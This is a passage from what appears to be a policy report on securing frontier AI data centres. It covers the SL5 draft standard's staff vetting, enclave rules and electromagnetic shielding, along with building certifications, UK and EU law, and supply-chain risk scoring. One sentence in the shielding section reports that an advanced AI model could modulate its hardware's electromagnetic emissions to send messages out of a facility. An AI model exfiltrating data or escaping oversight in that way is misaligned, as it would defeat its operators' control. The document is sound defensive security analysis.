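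The obligations are stricter at higher levels. Staff at the two lowest levels sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At SenL-3 they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at SenL-4 they give notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company, and the company closely monitors their use of the most sensitive systems.

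Two of the draft's rules are hard to apply together. Every terminal on the SL5 network must be in a hardened area called a Red Zone, and only staff at SenL-5, the top level, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. A researcher who works outside the enclave would therefore need either the same clearance as a custodian of the weights or a custodian to accompany her all day. A laboratory with several hundred researchers would have to either clear most of them to SenL-5, making that level much less selective, or employ many escorts.

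A company's checks are also weaker than a government's, because it can use only records that private employers may lawfully consult. The drafters list the privacy laws of California and Illinois as possible obstacles to monitoring, and they have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances but leave open whether it is enough for SL5. They address the weakness partly through a technical measure, the two-person rule, which prevents one disloyal employee from acting alone. For the rest they look to the government, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

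The US government may soon help AI companies vet their staff. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of support. Government involvement could also lead to restrictions that laboratories oppose. Just Security relays a report that officials considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Laboratories that employ many foreign researchers may prefer weaker private checks to such a rule.

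### Research speed and training across several sites

The most obvious objection to the SL5 draft is that it would slow research down. Researchers are used to changing code and running it immediately on the model they are studying. Under the draft, they would have to wait for each change to be tested and signed, and they could not bring a phone into the room. If only one laboratory adopted these rules, it might fall behind its competitors.

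Under the draft, the strictest rules apply only to the enclaves, and only to models that the laboratory has designated as needing them. Early experiments can go ahead quickly elsewhere on the network. The draft also separates preparation from use, so a laboratory could put up the building and order the hardware now while continuing to work as before. This approach works well for exploratory work on small models. It is less satisfactory for research on the largest model, because all of that work has to happen inside the enclave, and methods that worked at small scale often fail on the largest model.

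Nobody has published measurements of how much time researchers would lose to the rules. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading laboratories. A trial there could time the same research task under both sets of rules, which would be much more informative than either side's predictions.

Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with the draft. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, but companies are linking distant data centres because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. The data limit makes the conflict severe, because sites that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights, and a full set contains about as many numbers as the model has weights. To send a terabyte of gradients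 once a day, the sites would need a connection of about 93 megabits per second, which a thief could also use to take a terabyte of weights in a day.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rules. One idea, which they call speculative, is for the sites to train separately and exchange gradients once a day on encrypted drives. This might work for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step. They have also asked for evidence on whether several encryption devices in series can protect a long-distance link against a capable state. If the devices can, the ban on direct connections would be easier to relax, although a faster link would still weaken the data limit. Training methods that exchange much less data would help with both problems.

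A different criticism is that the approach starts from the wrong kind of site. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation on a design exercise, concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". It describes a custom-built alternative with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. RAND, where Comer works, develops a similar design in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. That design is for running finished models, with only the features needed to do so and mathematical proofs for critical components. RAND considers it possible with existing technology, but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. A site with fixed software could not train new models, because training code changes constantly. The SL5 enclave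 is a compromise between a general-purpose site and a fixed-software one, with as little software as possible but a controlled way to replace it.

### Obstacles to an SL5 certificate

The SL5 draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Under those rules, a government official accredits the room. The draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, so the result is a first-party declaration, even though the draft uses the terms of certification. Even an honest officer may face pressure from colleagues who want to start a training run. The draft lists the value of self-certification as an open question.

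An independent certifier could not simply take over, because too much of the standard is unfinished. The draft contains only 43 controls. The full version is meant to build on Impact Level 6, a demanding set of US defence requirements, but the draft has not yet been mapped to it. A site could meet all 43 controls and still lack many of the ordinary safeguards that SL5 would require.

The laboratory also decides which of its models count as protected. This is sensible while nobody agrees on how to measure dangerous capabilities, but a laboratory could set its threshold just above its current best model and truthfully report that every protected model is in an enclave. A certificate would need to state the threshold, the models it covers and the data limit, since two sites could both comply with the draft while one let a thief remove a model a hundred times faster than the other.

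The certifier should not be the task force or its successor. According to MATS, Thiergart founded and now heads Security Level 5, a technology laboratory meant to make that level of security achievable. A group that builds prototypes will learn where its rules are impractical, which is useful for the next draft, but the same work means it would not be a disinterested judge of whether a site built to those rules is secure.

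### Britain's research programme

Several of these difficulties come from missing technology, which is the subject of the British programme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre run it jointly. Their call for information, published on 29 January 2026, names four dangers: the theft of models, the exposure of sensitive data, interference with a system's behaviour or service, and damage caused by autonomous agents. It proposes eight areas of research:

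- *Cross-domain solutions*, which control what passes between networks of different trust, adapted to the large flows of data in AI work.
- *Trusted computing*, including attestation that covers the model weights and agents as well as the hardware and software.
- *Digital rights management for models*, to prevent unauthorised copying and confirm that a machine is running the approved weights.
- *Verifiable confidential computing*, with better resistance to side channels, meaning leaks through clues such as timing or power use.
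- *Advanced cryptography* that exposes less of the data and the model during use.
- *Monitoring of the fast links* between accelerators, servers and storage.
- *Observability*, or deciding which measurements staff need in order to detect and investigate an attack on a whole AI system.
- *Defences against extraction*, in which an attacker learns about a model or its data from its answers.

The work on fast links could supply the inspection equipment that accelerator networks lack. Better cross-domain devices could reduce the bottleneck at an enclave's boundary. Research on extraction would help the public services that SP 800-239 covers, where limiting outgoing data is little use because the attacker wants the answers themselves.

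The UK government also asked respondents how mature each technology was, how much it would reduce performance, whether operators could add it to existing sites, and what tests would give people confidence in the results. The answers are to shape technical pilots, in which the programme will evaluate different approaches in a controlled environment. The government said it might also publish a short summary of the themes. Meanwhile, British operators can adapt existing security frameworks. The agenda for the NIST workshop includes a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on applying the National Cyber Security Centre's general assessment framework to an AI supercomputer.

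## Physical protection, power, cooling and continuity of service

Certification of buildings is much further along than certification against the AI drafts. An operator can already hire an independent assessor to grade a data centre's power, cooling and doors. But the grades come from an industry whose customers worried mostly about interruptions, so a laboratory worried about theft has to check what a given grade covers.

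### A walk through the site

An assessor can start at the fence and work inwards. The first checks are how close a vehicle can get to the wall, whether the cameras cover the area behind the generators, and how quickly the guards react. Setting off an alarm at three in the morning tests the guards' reaction better than reading their instructions does.

At the entrance, the assessor watches whether people hold the door for one another, then compares the list of working badges with the list of people who still need one. Mismatches are most likely among contractors, because their employer knows when they leave but the site operator may not. An AI site may also run its first halls while builders finish the next, so many contractors can hold badges at once.

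Door logs and camera recordings are most useful when checked against each other. An assessor might pick ten log entries and ask for the matching footage, which shows whether the clocks agree and how soon the system overwrites old recordings. Starting from the footage and checking it against the log reveals more, because someone who appears on camera but not in the log probably walked in behind a colleague.

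Inside a shared hall, locked metal cages separate one customer's servers from another's. The assessor checks that each cage extends below a raised floor and above a false ceiling, and that no single key opens every rack.

Operational technology needs a different kind of inspection. The assessor asks for a list of every controller that runs power, cooling, fire protection and doors, then finds out who can log in from outside, whether the office network reaches the controllers, and whether staff could run the pumps by hand. Suppliers may keep their own remote connections to batteries and power inverters (foreign inverters are also subject to a US restriction). Scanning for weaknesses can crash an old controller and stop a pump, so it is safer to scan a spare or wait for maintenance.

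If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until the generators start. The convincing test is to cut the grid supply while the computers are working, because running a generator with nothing attached shows only that the engine starts. Operators are reluctant to cut the supply during a training run, so the assessor should ask when they last ran this test and at what load.

The same test should include cooling. Liquid-cooled accelerators can overheat very soon after the coolant stops flowing, so the pumps and their controls also need battery power.

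Fire protection sometimes weakens security. Many buildings unlock doors when the fire alarm sounds so that people can get out, and an intruder could set off the alarm to get through them. The assessor should find out which doors unlock and who watches them.

The last item is a recovery drill, in which staff restore a real checkpoint to working machines and time the restoration. A log of what went wrong is better evidence than a signed statement that the drill succeeded.

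### What the building standards grade

EN 50600 is a European series of standards for data centre buildings, and ISO/IEC 22237 is its international counterpart. TIA-942 is an American standard. The Uptime Institute, a company, both writes the criteria for the tiers and issues the certificates.

| Scheme | What it grades | Where protection against intruders appears |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Availability classes 1 to 4 | Separate protection classes 1 to 4, area by area |
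| TIA-942 | Ratings 1 to 4 for telecommunications, architecture, electrical and mechanical systems | Within the architectural rating |
| Uptime Institute tiers | Tiers I to IV for power and cooling | Outside the tier |

The four availability levels mean roughly the same thing in all three schemes. A level 1 site has no spare equipment, and a level 2 site has spare components. At level 3, staff can take any component out of service for maintenance while the computers keep running. A level 4 site also keeps running after any single unexpected failure.

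EN 50600 classifies access separately. Areas in protection class 1 are open to the public, and those in class 2 are open to all authorised staff and visitors. Class 3 limits entry to specified people, and class 4 to those among them who need to be there. TIA-942 combines more subjects in one document. According to TIA, the current edition covers fire protection, physical security, monitoring and surveillance as well as power, cooling and telecommunications.

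Suppose a site has two grid connections, two sets of generators and two cooling loops, and one of each can carry the whole load. Suppose also that technicians prop the loading door open in summer, every badge opens every hall, and all the racks share one key. The Uptime Institute could still award Tier IV, because none of these security faults affects power or cooling. An assessor using EN 50600 might report availability class 4 but put the computer room in protection class 2. Under TIA-942, the architectural rating would fall, and the overall rating is the lowest of the four. The duplicate equipment may also help an intruder, since a second cooling loop adds another set of controllers and perhaps another maintenance firm.

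Protection class 4 is very different from a RAND security level. It mostly describes who may enter a room, so a customer cannot tell from it whether the room would withstand a criminal group or an intelligence service.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, launched a more flexible certificate, the Mark of Trust, in January 2026. It has one version for facilities and another for services, according to Data Centre Review's *BSI launches ‘Mark of Trust’ scheme for data centres*. Both consist of modules on subjects ranging from business continuity to carbon and water use, and each company can take them in any order. An operator whose neighbours mainly worry about water can therefore start with water use. However, a customer who sees only the mark cannot assume that anyone assessed physical security, and has to ask which modules the company passed.

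BK Gulf, an engineering and construction contractor in the United Arab Emirates, received BSI's mark for the "Availability and Protection" module after a pilot. A contractor's certificate cannot show whether guards at a finished site check badges, so the customer also needs to know whose work it covers. BSI plans to update the modules and their requirements as the industry changes, so the certificate's date also matters.

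### Rooms built to intelligence-agency rules

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the US rules for classified rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one continuous barrier. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and limits how much sound can escape. Every entrance and exit needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

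Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock all secret material in approved containers when they leave, and within five if the material stays accessible. Staff can't lock a hall of running servers in containers, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply, and a remote site would need its own guards.

The draft requires traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a Weight Enclave to pass through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit or cable carriers with alarms. The rules for ordinary secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic. Its overview mentions only "nearby connections", while the control covers all enclave traffic. Taken literally, the control would require alarmed conduit from an enclave in Texas to a researcher's office in San Francisco. This discrepancy will need to be resolved before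 anyone can certify a site with a distant office.

The draft bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones, which would also change camera checks. Recordings might cover only the approaches, and the assessor would have to rely on door logs, motion sensors and escorts' records for activity inside. However, the ban appears in a control on conferencing equipment, so it may not be meant to cover security cameras.

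A laboratory would apply only part of ICD 705. Which part depends on whether it is concerned only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and the loss of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, does little to protect weights, but it helps prevent outsiders from overhearing researchers discuss a new training method.

### What 100 decibels of shielding stops

Racks that hold protected models need shielding of their own. It has to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, a figure that Thiergart and colleagues take from an NSA specification. Decibels are logarithmic, so the conversion is:

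> power ratio = 10^(decibels ÷ 10) = 10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10,000,000,000

A signal outside the rack therefore has one ten-billionth of the power it would have without the shield. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver that could pick up the unshielded signal from a kilometre away would have to come within about a centimetre. The calculation is only rough at such short distances.

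The shielding is meant to stop a nearby spy from inferring secrets from the equipment's electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary these emissions to send messages out of the building. An encryption key is a more realistic target than terabytes of weights, and it might be enough to obtain the model. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers are carried on encrypted drives, so a spy who learned the key and stole one drive would have the model.

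Signals can also escape along the power supply, which the draft addresses with dedicated power conditioning. Every coolant pipe, cable and door seam is a possible gap, and a site with duplicate cooling has more pipes to seal. A certifier should therefore measure the rack after installation, with everything connected, rather than rely on the manufacturer's figure.

The drafters have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding when the room around them is also shielded. A rack rated at 60 decibels, for example, would let through 10,000 times as much power as one rated at 100. They also have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones share.

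### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's NIS2 directive already binds many private data centres. The British bill is not yet law, and the American law applied only to the federal government.

NIS2 took effect in 2023 and gave EU countries until October 2024 to write it into national law. Several missed the deadline, so operators have to check each country's rules. Data centre providers have to manage security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A 2024 EU regulation adds requirements on utilities, perimeters and physical access. It also treats a breach of physical access to a data centre as a significant incident, even if the computers keep running. However, a site that a company owns and runs only for itself is not a data centre service under NIS2. A laboratory with its own training site could therefore fall outside these rules, unless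 it sells a service that NIS2 covers, such as cloud computing.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover such sites. In January, Comms Council UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading* (2026) said the bill was expected to become law in mid-2026, but it is still before Parliament. The Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November, and the Lords will consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, its data centre duties will not take effect until secondary legislation brings them into force. For now, Britain has no minimum security or resilience requirements for data centres, although the government designated them critical national infrastructure in 2024.

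According to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the bill would cover sites with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses them only for its own computing. Any large AI site would exceed both thresholds, since Clark's *Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the government's AI Growth Zones as sites for more than 500 megawatts. The bill's definition of a data centre includes the hall and its power supply, cooling and security systems, so a landlord who rents out space would probably be the responsible party.

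Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which gives assessors no specific threshold to test against, although a code of practice will guide compliance. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could inspect sites, interview staff and impose daily fines. Operators would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72, as Business Quarter notes, and they would also have to report near misses. The bill exempts services that handle secret or top secret data for the government, so some of the most sensitive AI work could fall outside Ofcom's oversight.

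In the United States, the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 required the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for federal data centres. In June, *A key US data center law covering security and sustainability* (Udinmwen, 2026) warned that the law was about to lapse with no replacement expected. It has probably lapsed. A stopgap funding bill in September extended a law on sharing cyber threat information and two federal technology programmes, but *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) does not list the data centre law among the extensions. This evidence is indirect, so an agency should confirm the law's status before citing it in a contract. Congress could still act, and *Federal Data Centers*, a November report by its audit office, GAO, describes an opportunity to improve how agencies buy and run these sites.

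Singapore has moved faster. In October its parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to have licences, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator will be able to fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore. Licensing gives the regulator power over operators that voluntary certification does not.

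### Two outages as a test

In September 2025, lithium-ion backup batteries caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving them. Hundreds of government systems went offline, and the fire destroyed a shared drive of civil servants' files that had no copy elsewhere. Keeping the batteries in a separate fire compartment, as a good building standard would recommend, would probably have limited the damage. A higher tier rating would not have saved the files, because tiers do not cover data backups, but a recovery drill would have shown that the files had no backup.

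The outage that the UK government cites in support of its bill poses a harder problem for the standards. In July 2022, two data centres serving one NHS trust failed during the same heatwave. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust incurred £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs. A second site is usually meant to take over if the first fails, but both sites faced the same weather, and an assessor who grades each building separately could miss that shared risk. Designers are supposed to allow for extreme local temperatures, but Britain broke its temperature record that month, so a design based on past weather might still have fallen short.

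The bill's data centre rules might not have helped either. If the trust ran the two sites purely for its own use, the rules would have covered them only above 10 megawatts, far more than a hospital's computers are likely to draw. The 2018 regulations that the bill amends already applied to NHS trusts as health providers but did not prevent the outage.

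## Assessing suppliers and components

Guards and door logs protect equipment only after it arrives at the data centre. Before that, a server passes through several companies, and any of them could alter it, fit a flawed part or come under a hostile government's control. Supply-chain risk covers these dangers, as well as the chance that a needed part becomes unavailable.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), usually known as SP 800-161, sets out NIST's procedure for managing supply-chain risk. An operator lists and ranks what it buys and finds out who makes it. It then analyses the threats and weaknesses, scores the risks, responds to them and watches for changes. The guide is voluntary for private companies. It covers information technology in general, so the operator of an AI site has to adjust some of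 the guide's assumptions.

### Inventory, ranking and mapping

The inventory covers suppliers, contracts and products. For each component, the guide's sample plan has fields for the manufacturer, model, serial number, firmware version and rack. The inventory should also include items obtained outside the normal purchasing process, such as open-source software and anything staff buy on a company card. For example, a technician might replace a failed optical transceiver, the plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light for a fibre cable, with one from an online marketplace. Nobody will assess the new part unless the inventory covers such purchases.

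The operator then ranks components by the damage their failure or compromise could do, which the guide calls criticality analysis. Working downwards, it starts from an activity such as training and identifies the systems needed, then the components in those systems. It also works upwards, picking a component and tracing what would happen if it broke, became unavailable or fell under an attacker's control. The downward analysis identifies the accelerators at once but can easily miss the management controller, a cheap chip that takes no part in training. Working upwards from this controller shows that altered firmware in it could affect every server of the same model. Boyens and colleagues recommend reviewing the ranking at least once a year.

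The next step is to find out who supplies the suppliers. In a draft guide to researching suppliers, NIST (2024) puts companies that sell directly to the buyer in the first tier, their suppliers in the second, and so on. Mapping each further tier gives the buyer more information, but the difficulty and cost rise exponentially, so most operators can afford to map only their critical components in depth. The map may also show that the buyer has less choice than it thought. If two server makers buy their management controllers from the same firm, a flaw at that firm affects both.

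### Questions for a supplier

An assessor first checks whether the law bans the supplier, which could make further research unnecessary. For the rest, Boyens and colleagues provide a long questionnaire, which NIST has offered as a fillable form since December 2025. Together with NIST's research guide, it covers six main subjects:

- *Foreign ownership or control.* Does a foreign government have the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide matters that affect the company's management? Even a privately owned company may be subject to laws that make it share designs or source code with a security service.
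- *Place of manufacture.* Where does the company design, make, test, package and store the product? NIST warns that the "country of origin" may be only the country of assembly, while the subcomponents come from elsewhere.
- *Development practice.* Who can change the source code, how does the company vet those people, and does it monitor the compilers that turn the code into working firmware?
- *Incident history.* What breaches has the company suffered, how serious were they, and what did it change afterwards?
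- *Substitutes.* Who else makes the product, what would it cost to switch, and does the buyer hold a reserve?
- *Subcontractors.* Has the supplier identified its own critical suppliers, with their owners and locations, and does it pass the buyer's security requirements down to them?

Suppliers can easily give reassuring answers to many of the questions. For example, a supplier is unlikely to say no when asked whether it uses trustworthy software development tools. An assessor would learn more by picking a delivered server and asking for the records that trace its management controller back to the factory. Boyens and colleagues accept self-declarations, certificates, site visits and independent assessments as evidence, with stricter methods for more critical products.

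They also caution that a warning sign does not by itself make a supplier unacceptable. Foreign manufacture is one of their warning signs, but a buyer who rejected every accelerator with foreign-made parts would probably find none to buy. Some questions, such as whether only US citizens can enter the development environment, assume an American buyer, so a British operator would have to rewrite them.

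NIST (2026) finalised the research guide in July and describes it as covering the minimum reasonable research on a potential supplier. A critical component needs more research.

### What a hardware bill of materials adds

A hardware bill of materials records some of the information requested in the questionnaire in a computer-searchable form. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a common format in *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). The vendor can list the manufacturers and their locations, part numbers, versions, and the companies that did the assembly and testing, both for the finished product and for the parts inside it. If the vendor bought a complete assembly from another firm, it lists that assembly's parts beneath it. For example, an accelerator board might appear with its memory, voltage regulators and connectors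 underneath.

In CISA's example, a lockdown closes businesses in Shenzhen, and the buyer searches the location field for that city to find the affected products. After a break-in at a component maker, a data centre operator could use the same kind of search to find every server that contains the company's parts. Without this data, it would have to ask each server maker and wait for a reply.

The format is voluntary and describes the product at the time of sale, so a later repair can make the list wrong. It includes the provider of a component's firmware but not where that firmware came from, and a separate bill of materials covers software. CISA's working group found that the formats needed further work before suppliers and buyers could exchange the lists reliably.

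A more basic limit is that the list records only what the vendor says should be in the machine. It cannot reveal a chip swapped in transit, or a hidden circuit in a genuine chip from a reputable factory. An assessor can open a few machines and compare the parts with the list, but this will catch only fairly crude substitutions.

### An accelerator's route to the rack

The design of an AI accelerator combines the chip company's own circuits with blocks licensed from other firms. A dishonest engineer, compromised design software or an altered licensed block could add a hidden function to the design, and every chip of that model would then contain it.

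The chip company usually sends the finished layout to a separate manufacturer, a step called tapeout. The manufacturer turns the layout into masks, the patterns for printing circuits onto silicon wafers. An attacker who altered the layout or masks could install a backdoor, which Thiergart and colleagues warn would bypass all other security mechanisms. This would be very difficult because the attacker would have to change an extremely complex design without breaking the chip or failing the factory's tests. A capable state might still consider it worth the effort.

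During packaging, workers join the chip to its memory and seal both into a module. At some point during manufacture, the chip also receives the keys that prove its identity. Anyone who copied these keys could make another device pass attestation as a genuine accelerator. A thief could also take faulty modules from the scrap and sell them as good ones, so the NIST questionnaire asks whether suppliers destroy scrap parts securely.

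The server maker then mounts the accelerators alongside management controllers, network cards and other parts from many companies, and loads the firmware. Tampering is probably easier at this stage, because replacing firmware or adding a small component to a circuit board takes much less skill than altering a chip, and more people handle the product.

During shipping, the server may wait in warehouses and pass through a distributor. Someone could open the crate and change a part, or replace the whole machine with a used or counterfeit one. Boyens and colleagues suggest tamper-evident packaging, controlled distribution and a documented chain of custody. The same precautions should apply to spare parts, which keep arriving for years after the site opens.

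An attack early in the supply chain is hard to carry out but affects a great many machines, while an attack in a warehouse is easier but affects perhaps one shipment. Testing a small sample of chips has some chance of finding a change to the design, because every chip has it. Sample testing would probably miss a single altered server, so the buyer also needs to check the seals and custody records of every delivery.

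### Scoring the risks

The guide's sample method rates the threat and the weakness separately, each from low to critical. One table converts this pair of ratings into a likelihood, and a second combines the likelihood with the impact:

| Impact | Unlikely | Moderately likely | Highly likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | High | Critical | Critical |
| High | Moderate | High | High | Critical |
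| Moderate | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

Another common method is to number the levels and multiply likelihood by impact. The register below applies both methods to four components, with likelihood numbered from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely) and impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The ratings are illustrative and do not describe any real site.

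| Component and event | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Level in NIST's table | Available response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller arrives with altered firmware | Highly likely (3) | Critical (4) | 12 | Critical | Isolate its network; accept only signed firmware |
| Intruder hijacks cooling controller through its supplier's connection | Highly likely (3) | Moderate (2) | 6 | Moderate | Remove remote access; prepare to run pumps by hand |
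| Accelerator arrives with a hidden circuit | Unlikely (1) | Critical (4) | 4 | High | Test samples; control shipping; few substitutes |
| Optical transceiver is counterfeit | Moderately likely (2) | Moderate (2) | 4 | Moderate | Use authorised sellers; keep a second supplier |

Multiplication ranks the accelerator below the cooling controller and level with the transceiver. NIST's table ranks it above both, because the table rates every critical impact as at least "high".

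The accelerator's likelihood comes from a moderate threat and a low weakness. If the assessor rates the weakness as moderate instead, the likelihood rises from 1 to 2 and the product doubles to 8. The accelerator then moves from joint last to second, above the cooling controller, but its rating in NIST's table stays at "high".

Very little evidence supports that one-level change. In the guide's sample definitions, a low weakness has limited exposure and is unlikely to be exploited, while a moderate one is moderately exposed and difficult to exploit. Few people outside the chip company could tell which description fits a particular accelerator. IAPS notes in its discussion of side-channel attacks that proprietary designs make AI hardware hard for independent researchers to study.

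The multiplication itself is also unsound, because the numbers are ordinal and show only the order of the levels, not the distance between them. A critical impact is scored as twice as bad as a moderate one, but the theft of a leading model could easily be a hundred times worse than a day without cooling. An assessor could just as reasonably number the four impacts 1, 3, 9 and 27, which keeps the same order. The products would then be 81 for the management controller, 27 for the accelerator, 9 for the cooling controller and 6 for the transceiver, putting the accelerator second even though nobody had changed their opinion of it.

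NIST's table avoids the arithmetic, but each cell still depends on someone's judgement. Boyens and colleagues see advantages in estimating probabilities and monetary losses, which an operator can combine in a mathematically defensible way. This should work for transceivers, because an operator can count how many fail or turn out to be counterfeit. It is much less convincing for hidden circuits, where the estimates would be mostly guesswork. Under any method, adding up the rows is a mistake if they overlap. For example, one corrupt server maker could alter both the management controller and the accelerator boards, and a simple total would count that risk twice.

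A more cautious way to use the register is to require a response to every item with a critical impact, whatever its likelihood, and use the scores only to rank the rest.

### Responses, contracts and monitoring

An operator can accept a risk, avoid it by not buying the product, reduce it with safeguards, or transfer or share it, for example with the supplier. Boyens and colleagues say each safeguard should have a timetable and a named person responsible for it. They also warn that a response can create a larger risk than the one it addresses. For example, an operator might replace a suspect cooling controller with a product from a small firm that goes bankrupt a year later and stops issuing security updates.

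One suggestion is blind buying, in which the seller does not learn who will use the product or for what. This makes it harder to tamper with a particular customer's order. It could work for a few hundred transceivers, but a company that orders a hundred thousand accelerators cannot hide what they are for.

Contracts should make the security requirements a condition of award and extend them to subcontractors. They should also oblige the supplier to report vulnerabilities and incidents, provide for regular checks, and let the buyer end the contract if the risk becomes unacceptable. The guide advises against simply taking the cheapest bid that meets the technical requirements, because this gives suppliers no reason to offer better security. An AI site would also benefit from asking for notice before the supplier moves a factory or changes who writes its firmware.

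Buyers monitor suppliers through regular reviews and reassess them after events such as a change of owner, a move to a foreign factory, a ransomware attack on the supplier, a counterfeit part or the discovery of an undisclosed function. Boyens and colleagues also describe two approved suppliers leaving a market. The buyer may then run short of parts, and it cannot be sure of any it finds from suppliers it has not vetted.

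Assessment results belong in a written supply-chain plan for the system. *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) covers this plan together with the security and privacy plans, so the three should agree on which components the system contains.

### Few vendors and little bargaining power

So few companies make the main AI components that a buyer often gains little from the right to reject a supplier or end a contract. The questionnaire covers the buyer's share of the supplier's sales, which is a good guide to how many of the other questions the supplier will take seriously. A cloud company that spends billions of dollars a year on accelerators might get an inspection of the factory. A small operator will probably get the standard contract, and a laboratory that rents its servers may have no contract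 with the chip company.

Buying accelerators from two companies gives only limited protection against supply-chain risk. Software written for one chip may need substantial changes to run well on another, so a laboratory cannot easily switch during a training run. The two companies may also share a manufacturer. NVIDIA, AMD and Google have all relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make their accelerators. A second supplier gives some protection against a design flaw in the first supplier's chips, but hardly any against sabotage at a shared factory or the loss of that factory.

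More suppliers also mean more companies to vet. In its draft guide, NIST asks buyers to weigh the danger of relying on a few suppliers against the greater chance that a larger group includes one on a government watchlist. Buying from several suppliers is therefore most useful for parts such as transceivers and cooling controllers, which several firms make and an operator can replace without rewriting its software.

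In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for several sources of critical components "where feasible" and for compensating measures where the market does not allow this. The laboratory should inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Accelerators in the enclaves need protection against tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and may erase that data if they detect an attack.

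If no supplier is acceptable, the draft suggests that the laboratory have the component custom-made and keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain it. A large laboratory could realistically do this for a management controller's firmware. Only a very rich company could design its own accelerator, and it would probably still depend on the same few factories.

Other requirements would be hard to impose on a powerful vendor. The laboratory is supposed to pass its security requirements down the chain and investigate fourth- and fifth-party suppliers (its suppliers' suppliers and the companies that supply those). It also has to assign the vendor's developers the sensitivity levels it uses for its own staff. A chip company with thousands of engineers and many customers is unlikely to let one customer vet its staff. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply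 some components from approved manufacturers, but private companies can use it only if they work for the government.

The SL5 draft also depends heavily on NIST SP 800-161. Six of its nine supply-chain controls are mainly instructions to apply that guide. The guide's sample method rates a weakness by how easily an attacker with "moderate capabilities" could exploit it, whereas the SL5 draft is written for attacks by the most capable states. A laboratory that copied the sample ratings would underestimate its risks, so an SL5 assessor should insist on new definitions for them.

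Joint demands would probably achieve more than individual contracts. If the main laboratories and cloud companies asked for the same security features while a chip was still being designed, the vendor would have a commercial reason to include them. The SL5 Task Force already brings many of these buyers together with chip providers, although its draft does not commit any buyer to purchasing the result.

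### Moving supply chains out of China

IAPS wants governments to act where individual buyers cannot. It warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. It considers components made in China especially risky, though it says products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Dependence on Chinese parts also lets an adversary cut off the supply. IAPS proposes that Western governments map which components come from China, then shift production to more trusted countries. In the United States, the Department of Commerce would lead the mapping and use its powers over technology imports and export licences to discourage Chinese sourcing.

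The main objections are cost and delay. New factories take years to build, and replacements may be more expensive or arrive late, while AI companies are trying to open sites as quickly as possible. The security benefit is also uncertain. A manufacturer could move final assembly to another country but keep buying the same Chinese subcomponents, which would change the product's official origin but remove little of the risk. A foreign intelligence service can also recruit an employee at a factory in a trusted country.

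The objection is much stronger against moving production than against mapping it. A map is comparatively cheap, and operators need one anyway to respond to a break-in or a shortage at a supplier. It would also let governments move production of the most dangerous parts first. NIST's draft guide suggests asking whether a component contains logic that stores or transmits data. Management controllers and networked cooling controllers do, so they should come well before pipes and plain copper cable. The larger danger with these simpler parts is an interruption in supply, which a stockpile would guard against at far lower cost than a new factory.

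## Government lists that exclude suppliers or countries of origin

Governments keep lists of companies and products that they exclude from some or all sales, so buying from a supplier may be illegal even if an operator has rated it low-risk in its risk register.

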